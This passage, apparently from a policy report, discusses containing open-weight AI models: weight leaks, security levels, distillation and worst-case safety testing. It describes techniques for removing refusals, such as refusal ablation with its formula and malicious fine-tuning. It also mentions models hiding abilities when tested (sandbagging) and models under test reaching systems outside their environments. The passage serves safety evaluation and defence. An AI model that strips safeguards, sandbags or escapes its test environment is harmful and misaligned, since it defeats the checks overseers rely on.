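The order against Fable 5 distinguished between Americans and foreigners, and Anthropic could obey it only by turning the model off for both. A developer cannot turn off a model this way once its files are published. Z.ai is a Chinese company, Hugging Face is American, and a user in any third country can download GLM-5.3 and pass it on. A government can order a website within its jurisdiction to delete the files, but a website elsewhere can keep them, and a traveller can carry the full model across a border on a pocket-sized drive.

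National rules can still restrain law-abiding companies, so a ban on a model already in circulation may stop a hospital from using it while a criminal continues to. Dries Buytaert's standard for blocking a release is whether the block would reduce the danger or merely move access to another country. NTIA concludes that restrictions work best on models that have not yet been widely released. Export rules, for example, can delay a model's first publication abroad much more easily than they can reverse it.

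### How a leak ends the stage

A copy that leaves the developer's machines by accident or theft has the same properties, so a leak before publication ends the containment stage, as it did for Stable Diffusion.

The same happened to Meta with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights that it announced on 24 February 2023. Meta reviewed researchers' applications case by case and gave copies to those it approved, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in The Verge. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files continued to circulate.

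A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest version of LLaMA on a laptop. The same software, much improved, now runs compressed versions of GLM-5.3. Meta had chosen to control access to LLaMA but lost the ability to do so within days. LLaMA was not especially dangerous by today's standards, and many researchers found the wider access useful.

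The risk grows with the number of people who hold a copy. Let q be the chance that one recipient leaks the weights and n the number of recipients. If the recipients' chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Here 1 − q is the chance that one recipient keeps the files secure, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them do. Suppose q is 0.5%. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with 10 recipients, 22% with 50, and 63% with 200. To give copies to 200 recipients and keep the total risk at 5%, a developer would need each recipient to have a leak chance of about one in 3,900.

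The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Recipients may use the same software, so one flaw could expose all their copies at once. Suppose 0.3 percentage points of each recipient's risk come from such a shared flaw and 0.2 from separate causes. With 200 recipients, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 33%. If the weights become public, one leaked copy does as much damage as 200, so the lower chance is an improvement.

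Attackers look for the weakest recipient. If one careless member of a group of ten has a 20% chance of leaking and the others have a 0.5% chance each, the total risk is 24%. Vetting may also become less thorough as the list grows, and someone who wants to leak the weights may feel safer among 200 suspects than among five. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking per month, ten recipients who hold copies for three months have a total risk of 14%.

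The developer can avoid most of this risk by letting outsiders test the model on the developer's own machines, so that adding testers does not create more copies of the model. The developer then has to protect those machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, gives a widely used scale for rating this protection, with five security levels defined by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

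| RAND level | Attacker that the defences should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
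| 5 | Top state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and concludes that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

Developers' public statements are hard to place on this scale because many companies use their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. This comes closest to RAND's third level, although Anthropic did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's levels two to four, depending on what a model can do, but these were targets and did not certify the defences already in place.

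The size of the files hardly slows a lawful download, but it can help stop a theft. Anthropic's measures included limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost nine days to extract GLM-5.3's 750 gigabytes. That would give the security team time to notice, though a thief who first compressed the model to 217 gigabytes would need two and a half days.

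How much security a stage needs also depends on whether and when the developer plans to publish the weights. A thief who steals them two weeks before publication gains only two weeks of early access, whereas a model that failed its tests might never become public without the theft. Models stopped at a gate therefore need the most protection, for as long as they are withheld.

Security has to work in both directions, because in 2026 several models under test reached computer systems outside their test environments.

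### Distillation without a leak

An outsider can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation. The outsider sends the model (the "teacher") many questions, collects the answers and trains another model (the "student") to produce similar ones.

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and before each token they assign a probability to every possible next one. Let p(w) be the probability that the teacher gives to token w, and s(w) the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

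−Σ p(w) · log s(w)

The sum is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A company that hosts a teacher model usually hides most of its probabilities and returns only the chosen tokens. This slows copying but does not prevent it, because the copier can train the student to reduce −log s(w) for the tokens in the answers, and over enough answers the average of −log s(w) approaches the full sum.

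In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a small blind comparison, human judges preferred the resulting model, Alpaca, 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

The comparison overstated what Alpaca had learned. Later in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, examined similar students. Human judges again rated the students' answers highly, but more targeted tests showed that the students had mainly learned the teacher's style. They improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, and the paper concluded that a better starting model mattered more than imitation.

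Distillation works better when the teacher's answers include its reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. A student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by trial and error. DeepSeek had full access to R1, while outsiders often see only a summary of a hosted model's reasoning.

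Some copiers compensate by querying a model many times. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from Anthropic and do not measure how much the exchanges improved each company's models.

A leak gives the recipient the whole model at once, while distillation takes time, money and a capable student model, and transfers only part of the teacher's ability. The host can watch for suspicious accounts and limit how many questions each may ask. The model's refusals also keep some dangerous answers out of the student's training data, though general skill in programming or reasoning can still pass to the student. Opening a model to all hosted users before releasing its weights lets copying begin, and the longer that stage lasts, the more examples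 a copier can collect. Limiting early access to a small, known group exposes the model to much less copying.

### Encryption software, gun files and leaked exploits

Governments have tried to restrict other things that people can copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that encrypts messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. It soon spread abroad, although US law treated strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version to rebuild the software.

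PGP shows how little an export rule can do to contain a small file that people want to share. The comparison with AI is weaker because PGP was easier to replace than a leading AI model is. Its mathematics had appeared in public journals, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent that ran on ordinary computers. Replacing a leading AI model takes a lot of computing power as well as skill, so holding back its weights can deny others an ability for a time. Holding back PGP mostly made encryption less convenient to get. The comparison is also limited because PGP mainly protected the people who used it, and the government's concern was losing the ability to read messages.

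In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. The State Department demanded their removal within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies appeared on file-sharing sites. It was too late to recall the files, as it would be for published model weights.

Someone who downloads a file for a 3D-printed gun still needs a printer, material and ammunition, and must make each gun separately. Police can seize the guns, and legislators can ban possession of them. A model's output may itself be digital, such as working attack code or a convincing fraudulent message, so there may be no object to intercept. Model weights are more like gun files when misuse requires materials, as with a biological weapon, and controls on those materials remain useful after the weights are public.

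The closest precedent for hacking is EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency developed for Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain. The agency had kept the exploit secret for years, but a single leak made it available to much less capable attackers.

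Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry. The victims were largely organisations that had not installed it. Early warning led to a patch but did not ensure that people installed it. Giving defenders a short head start before a model's release faces the same problem.

An exploit depends on particular flaws and becomes useless once everyone has patched them. A model that can find flaws may find others in the patched system, so no single patch protects against it. Defenders can also run the model on their own software and fix what it finds. The EternalBlue exploit helped them much less, because anyone who knew about the flaw already knew what to fix.

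### What still slows people down

Few people can run the largest models immediately after downloading them. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token, but all of its weights have to be in memory. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a guide from a company that makes software for running and training models, lists a memory requirement of 810 gigabytes for an 8-bit version, which is more than 20 times what a typical laptop has.

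Compression lowers the requirement at some cost in quality. Unsloth measured how often the compressed model's most likely next token matched the original's.

| File size in gigabytes | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| 217 | 73% |
| 239 | 79% |
| 343 | 89% |
| 467 | 94% |
| 684 | 97% |

The 239-gigabyte version runs on one powerful desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory or on two of Nvidia's small AI machines. Agreement on 79% of tokens does not show what share of the original's tasks the model can still do, because some differences are harmless choices between words, while a single wrong character can break a program. Someone attempting a long attack would have to test the compressed model on that task to know how much ability it had lost.

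Running the model well also takes skill. The operator must choose suitable software, divide the model among several processors and set it up to use tools. Such barriers are temporary, because once one team publishes a solution, other users no longer need the same expertise. For example, Unsloth found that many programs could not read part of the template that GLM-5.3 uses to format conversations, so it rewrote that part and published the correction. Instructions and convenient software spread for the same reason that altered models do.

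Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models require computing power and expertise. This argument is more convincing about people who retrain a model than about people who only use an altered one. Retraining a model of this size takes much more memory and skill than asking it questions. Once a professional team has published a stripped and compressed version, other people need only one suitable machine, or the money to rent one, to use it.

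When someone rents processors to run a model, the cloud company may know who they are and can close their account if it discovers abuse. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal demands such as takedown requests more useful against them than against small models. An attacker with a desktop machine can escape this control, but someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once needs many more processors and is more likely to depend on a supplier who could refuse service.

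People can also use an open-weight model through another company's hosted service. This makes the model easier to reach, since users don't need to buy hardware, but it also means a host can again monitor requests and block users. GLM-5.3's licence sets terms for large hosting companies, against which enforcement is most realistic. The terms do not cover hosts below the revenue threshold or stop hosts that ignore the licence.

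Websites such as Hugging Face can also make models harder to find or download. They can require approval before a download, remove models that people have altered for harmful purposes, and decide which models appear prominently in searches. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, told NTIA that most files posted online remain obscure unless a platform helps people find them. Removing an altered model from the main sites can therefore keep it from many casual users, even if copies remain elsewhere. This works less well for a famous model, because a determined user can find another copy by searching for its name.

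## Testing what others could make of the model

Developers usually test the finished model, with its refusals intact, before releasing it. But once the weights are public, the danger depends on the most harmful altered version that someone is able and willing to build.

A test of the finished version therefore gives only a lower bound. If A(v) is the harmful ability of version v, and V is the set of versions that outsiders could build, the quantity that matters is:

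max A(v), over all v in V

The finished version belongs to V, so its ability cannot exceed the maximum for V, but it can fall far below it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The finished model scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above 20%, which is about what human experts score. Testers who alter a model this way raise the lower bound on that maximum, although they can try only some of the versions in V.

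Few developers had published such tests by then. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release.

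### What prompting misses

Testers who cannot alter a model search for prompts that get around its refusals. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, because there are more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of search with tampering, which means changing a model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads a prompt.

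They started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. This gave them 65 altered models, including one that other researchers had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. They measured the result with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the scores for the original model and four of the suppression methods.

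| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the model altered by representation rerouting knew almost nothing about the subject. Its knowledge was still there, and tampering recovered nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The model in the last row resisted tampering better, but the suppression had also damaged its ability to write fluent text, so few people would want to use it.

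On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute then ran prompt attacks that they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning still did as well or better on 60 models. The host of a closed model can therefore also use fine-tuning to anticipate the threat from prompts that nobody has yet invented. The evidence is narrower than 65 independent models would provide, because all of them derive from the same small model and most are snapshots from different points in eight training runs.

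### The steps of a worst-case test

Testers first choose a harm and decide who might cause it. "Misuse in biology" is too vague to test, while "a novice with a basic technical background makes a known biological threat" suggests particular tasks and a particular level of help. The choice of actor also sets the budget for the remaining steps.

Next, the testers remove the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues' software offers two ways to do this. One is to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The other, called refusal ablation, needs no training. The testers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, r, is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with refusing. They then replace each weight matrix W with:

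W − (r·rᵀ / ‖r‖²)·W

This removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along r, so the model can no longer form the pattern that leads to a refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ablation preserved the quality of the model's ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did.

Removing refusals exposes only what the model can already do, so the testers also train it further on the harmful skill, or on harmless tasks that need the same skill. They also give it the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line. Developers use the term *malicious fine-tuning* for removing refusals and training the skill to imitate an attacker.

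The testers then measure the altered model's harmful ability. They also need to check its general ability, because clumsy tampering can damage a model, and a low score may then reflect the testers' poor work. *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of attacks and tests, measures both how readily an altered model complies with harmful requests and how well it does on a general knowledge exam.

Finally, the testers compare the scores with those of human experts, to judge whether the ability is high in absolute terms, and with those of models that people can already use, to estimate how much the release would add. The second comparison is valid only if the testers put as much effort into altering those models as into altering the new one.

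### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in June 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release to later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He noted that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the model and its worst-case study on 5 August.

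Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. When they rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell close to zero and its scores on general science questions did not drop.

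For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, using public and internal sets of biology questions. Early experiments indicated that its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three internal biology tests. It did not reach the expert baseline for finding mistakes in protocols. On four more tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, although on most tests another open-weight model already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

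For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The training barely helped, and the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up too early.

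OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It concluded that gpt-oss added little to existing risk, which contributed to its decision to publish the model.

The hacking result supports that decision better than the biology result does. METR (2025), a research organisation that OpenAI asked to review its method, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which measures how well a model finds mistakes in protocols. Much of the reassurance from "no better than o3" therefore came from that one skill, though o3 also fell short of experts on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so its best systems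 were already close to that threshold.

The comparison with other open-weight models may overstate how much risk gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, which may therefore be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

METR's review shows how much an outside check depends on its terms. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. METR considers five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled and the sixth, for clear criteria for a "High" rating, only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so outsiders can check how OpenAI altered and tested the model but not what score would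 have stopped the release.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for its Inkling models in 2026, with more outside testers and a less demanding form of fine-tuning. Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, broader misuse by people and by models using tools, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The tests of harmful requests paired each one with a similar-looking harmless request, which helps show whether a model is refusing indiscriminately.

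Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise a test. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found an ability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

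The company also trained versions of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make a harmful ability easier to use, and concluded that neither model meaningfully broadened access.

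Thinking Machines describes training that made the models compliant but, unlike OpenAI's study, no training to make them better at biology or hacking. Compliance training can reveal abilities that refusals hide, but it doesn't show how much a skilled team could add. For gpt-oss, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology, which suggests that omitting the skills training may not have mattered much for a model of similar strength. It would matter more if a model lacked a few skills that a specialist could teach it.

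Thinking Machines' July account gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the company would still have called "comparable". The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the strongest available.

### Why the gap grows with size

Testing the finished version becomes more misleading as models grow. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this with Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They define a model's *effective dangerous capability* as how well it can give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The *safety gap* is the difference in this capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the model as published.

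A direct measurement would need realistic harmful questions with correct answers, and publishing those could itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate the capability as a product:

accuracy on harmless questions about related knowledge × share of harmful requests the model answers

Suppose, hypothetically, that a small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that both comply with 5% of harmful requests. Multiplying these rates gives effective capabilities of 2% and 4%, so both models look safe. If someone strips the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the effective capabilities become 38% and 76%, an increase of 36 points for the small model and 72 for the large one. Refusal training keeps compliance low at every size, but knowledge grows with the model, so stripping the refusals exposes more capability in larger models.

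Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern: the gap widened with model size, and effective capability grew substantially after they removed the safeguards. This does not establish how much the real danger grows, because the product reflects danger only if a model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly will also write correct instructions. The product also gives credit for guessing, since a model that knows nothing and always complies would score 25% on questions with four options. The trend across sizes is therefore more informative than the value for any one model.

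Developers can therefore learn little about a larger model from a clean result on a small one, even if both received the same refusal training. They have to repeat the worst-case test on the large model, which is the most expensive to alter and run.

### Where a worst-case test falls short

OpenAI's testers had better training software than most attackers could get, but a determined attacker might still have outdone them on particular tasks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that their hacking data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model basic tools and did not try having one copy of a model plan and delegate tasks to others. Testers also have to cover many kinds of target, while an attacker can concentrate data and effort on one.

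Attackers can also use methods developed after the test. The weights do not change after release, but the software around them improves and computing gets cheaper. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, the 367 attempts that gpt-oss needed will cost about as much as 37 did before. An attacker can make that many attempts in private when searching a copy of a program for flaws, although on a live system they might alert the defenders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text per task, so earlier tests that allowed less text had underestimated them.

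A model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose, but testers can partly guard against this by training it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. Malicious fine-tuning is thus a better check for hidden abilities than asking questions. But demonstrations require testers who can already do the task, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so it would not work on a model that never attempted the task during training.

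Benchmarks measure potential harm only indirectly. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless questions about steps where people tend to get stuck. Someone may know the answers and still fail in a laboratory, or may find a route that doesn't require them. Trials with human participants measure the risk more directly. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only ordinary internet search. The trial tested knowledge without requiring participants to make anything, and its result depends on who took part and how long they had.

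Short testing periods make all of these problems worse. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, which ruled out a long search for specialised data or a months-long trial. The results of a short test can also become outdated before the release. SecureBio finished its analysis before the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its part of the study did not compare gpt-oss with either, although both were available by the time OpenAI published.

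### Choosing whose effort to imitate

A developer cannot test everything people might do with a model, so it has to decide how much effort is enough. In a taxonomy that appeared in August 2026, Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before the test begins, using six attributes that are each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it determines in a test |
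|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Invents new methods | Whether testers only prompt the model or also retrain it |
| Knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Complete mastery | Which steps testers can complete for the model |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | Whether testers work alone or as a team over many sessions |
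| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large dedicated facilities | Which software and equipment testers receive |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The computing budget |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | The length of the test, including time to learn the tools |

Two of Zhang's examples show why a single label such as "moderately capable" is too vague. One is a graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone over several months, with access to a university laboratory but little money. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and good technical skills who want a quick profit. The researcher already has the knowledge, so a test should measure how much the model helps with planning and use participants with similar training. The criminals know little about their targets, so a test should measure whether the model supplies that knowledge and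 speeds up their research.

Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that the developers describe attackers very differently. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, specifies someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining the terms, and some describe no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

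The money tiers allow a rough check of OpenAI's assumptions. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. An attacker who spends at least a million dollars on computing would outspend nearly all of these plotters, though perhaps not Aum Shinrikyo or a state. The historical costs cover whole operations, so the comparison overstates what such groups would have spent on a model.

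Testing based on a profile of one attacker can still miss how abilities spread after a release. METR gives the example of a biology company that extensively retrains an open-weight model for its own work and then publishes the result. The company means no harm, but it may give an attacker with little money or skill a model they could never have made themselves. OpenAI's terms excluded this case from METR's review. To cover it, a developer would have to assume the skill and budget of the best-equipped group likely to publish an altered version, then measure how much that version helps someone with far less of both.

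The taxonomy makes these choices visible and lets readers compare tests, but the developer still has to make them. It doesn't estimate how likely a particular attacker is to exist, and Zhang calls the highest money tier preliminary because data on expensive operations are sparse. The taxonomy would be most useful in practice if developers published the profile before the results, because they could not then explain away a worrying score by deciding that the test had assumed too capable an attacker.

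### What a result justifies

If testers get a model to do something dangerous, someone else can do it too, but another team may succeed even where the testers fail. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

A failed attempt still provides evidence, and its strength depends on how good the test is. Let p again be the chance that a model is dangerous before the test, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f its false-alarm rate. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

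p·(1 − s) / [p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)]

The table uses the invented figures from the earlier calculation, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a harm of 5,000 if someone publishes a dangerous model, and a benefit of 100 from publishing.

| Chance of danger before the test | Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass | Expected harm of publishing after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
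| 2% | 60% | 0.9% | 45 |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 100 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 500 |
| 20% | 95% | 1.4% | 68 |

A test that justifies publishing a weak model is inadequate for a strong one, which is more likely to be dangerous. If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, passing a test that catches 60% of dangerous models brings the expected harm well below the benefit. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm after a pass is still five times the benefit, and the developer would need a much better test. A developer therefore cannot assume that passing last year's test means the same thing for this year's model.

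The clearest reason to hold weights back is that an altered version of the model performs a harmful task, or a critical part of one, better than available models do after similar treatment. Scores that are still rising when the testers run out of time or money also justify a hold, since an attacker could continue from there. The decision should depend on what testers find the model can do once its refusals are removed, not just on whether they can be removed, because testers can remove them from every current open-weight model.

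A negative finding supports release when the testers worked at least as hard as the attacker they had in mind and the model still failed by a wide margin. The finding is stronger if several methods level off at about the same score and the failures come from weaknesses that an attacker could not easily fix. The August 2025 hacking result for gpt-oss met most of these conditions. Retraining, extra examples and repeated sampling each added little, and the model lacked the general persistence that a long attack requires. The biology result had a smaller margin and relied more on the comparison with models that people could already use.

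That comparison can justify a release even when the altered model is fairly capable, but it becomes less reassuring when developers apply it repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of ability even if each is only slightly stronger than the last, so they recommend judging absolute ability as well.

Negative findings also become less reliable over time, because testers can use only the methods available when they run the tests, while the weights may circulate for years. The margin has to be wide enough to cover later improvements in tools and training. If it isn't, the developer can keep the model hosted and test it again with better methods.

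## Safeguards that stay in the weights after release

When tests find a danger, a developer can withhold the weights or repair the model before releasing it. A repair protects an open-weight model only if it is part of the weights and takes real effort to undo. Filters and account monitoring run outside the weights, so they do not meet this requirement. The UK AI Security Institute still considers published filters useful because they can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give companies a safeguard to build into their products.

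Trained refusals remain in the released weights, but they are easy to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute, dozens of examples and a few minutes of training can undo even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering. Refusal training is this fragile because it mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities.

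### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. In a simple form, the developer adjusts the weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

R(θ) − c·F(θ)

R(θ) is the model's error on text it should still predict well, F(θ) is its error on text about the dangerous subject, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Training lowers R(θ) and raises F(θ). Other methods, such as representation rerouting (also called circuit breaking), scramble the model's internal activations when it processes text about the subject. Che and colleagues recovered nearly all the biology knowledge that representation rerouting had hidden.

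The formula describes the model on the day of release and ignores what an attacker does next. Tamper-resistant training includes the attack. The best-known method, TAR, appeared in 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues. In simplified form, it minimises:

R(θ) + λ·E[H(a(θ))]

Here a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the model after that attack, and H measures how well the attacked model does on the dangerous subject. E is the average over many attacks, and λ balances the two aims. In each round, the training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would restore less of that ability.

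Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's safeguards held through thousands of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a related method and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because in outside tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

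Casper and colleagues report the same pattern across the field. Developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. One likely reason defences fail under outside attack is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, while a real attacker can choose any other. If a developer adds such a safeguard during a containment stage, its own test is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works, and a separate team needs to attack the model, free to change methods.

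### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learns a subject, an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of reviving what it already knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

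To build the filter, they had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on such biology. They treated any training document that contained at least two of the terms as suspect. In the main phase of training, they removed every suspect document, which was 8.4% of the total. In the final phase, one version of the filter again removed every suspect document (9.4%). A more selective version passed the suspect documents to a small classifier, a program trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and removed 5.0%. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

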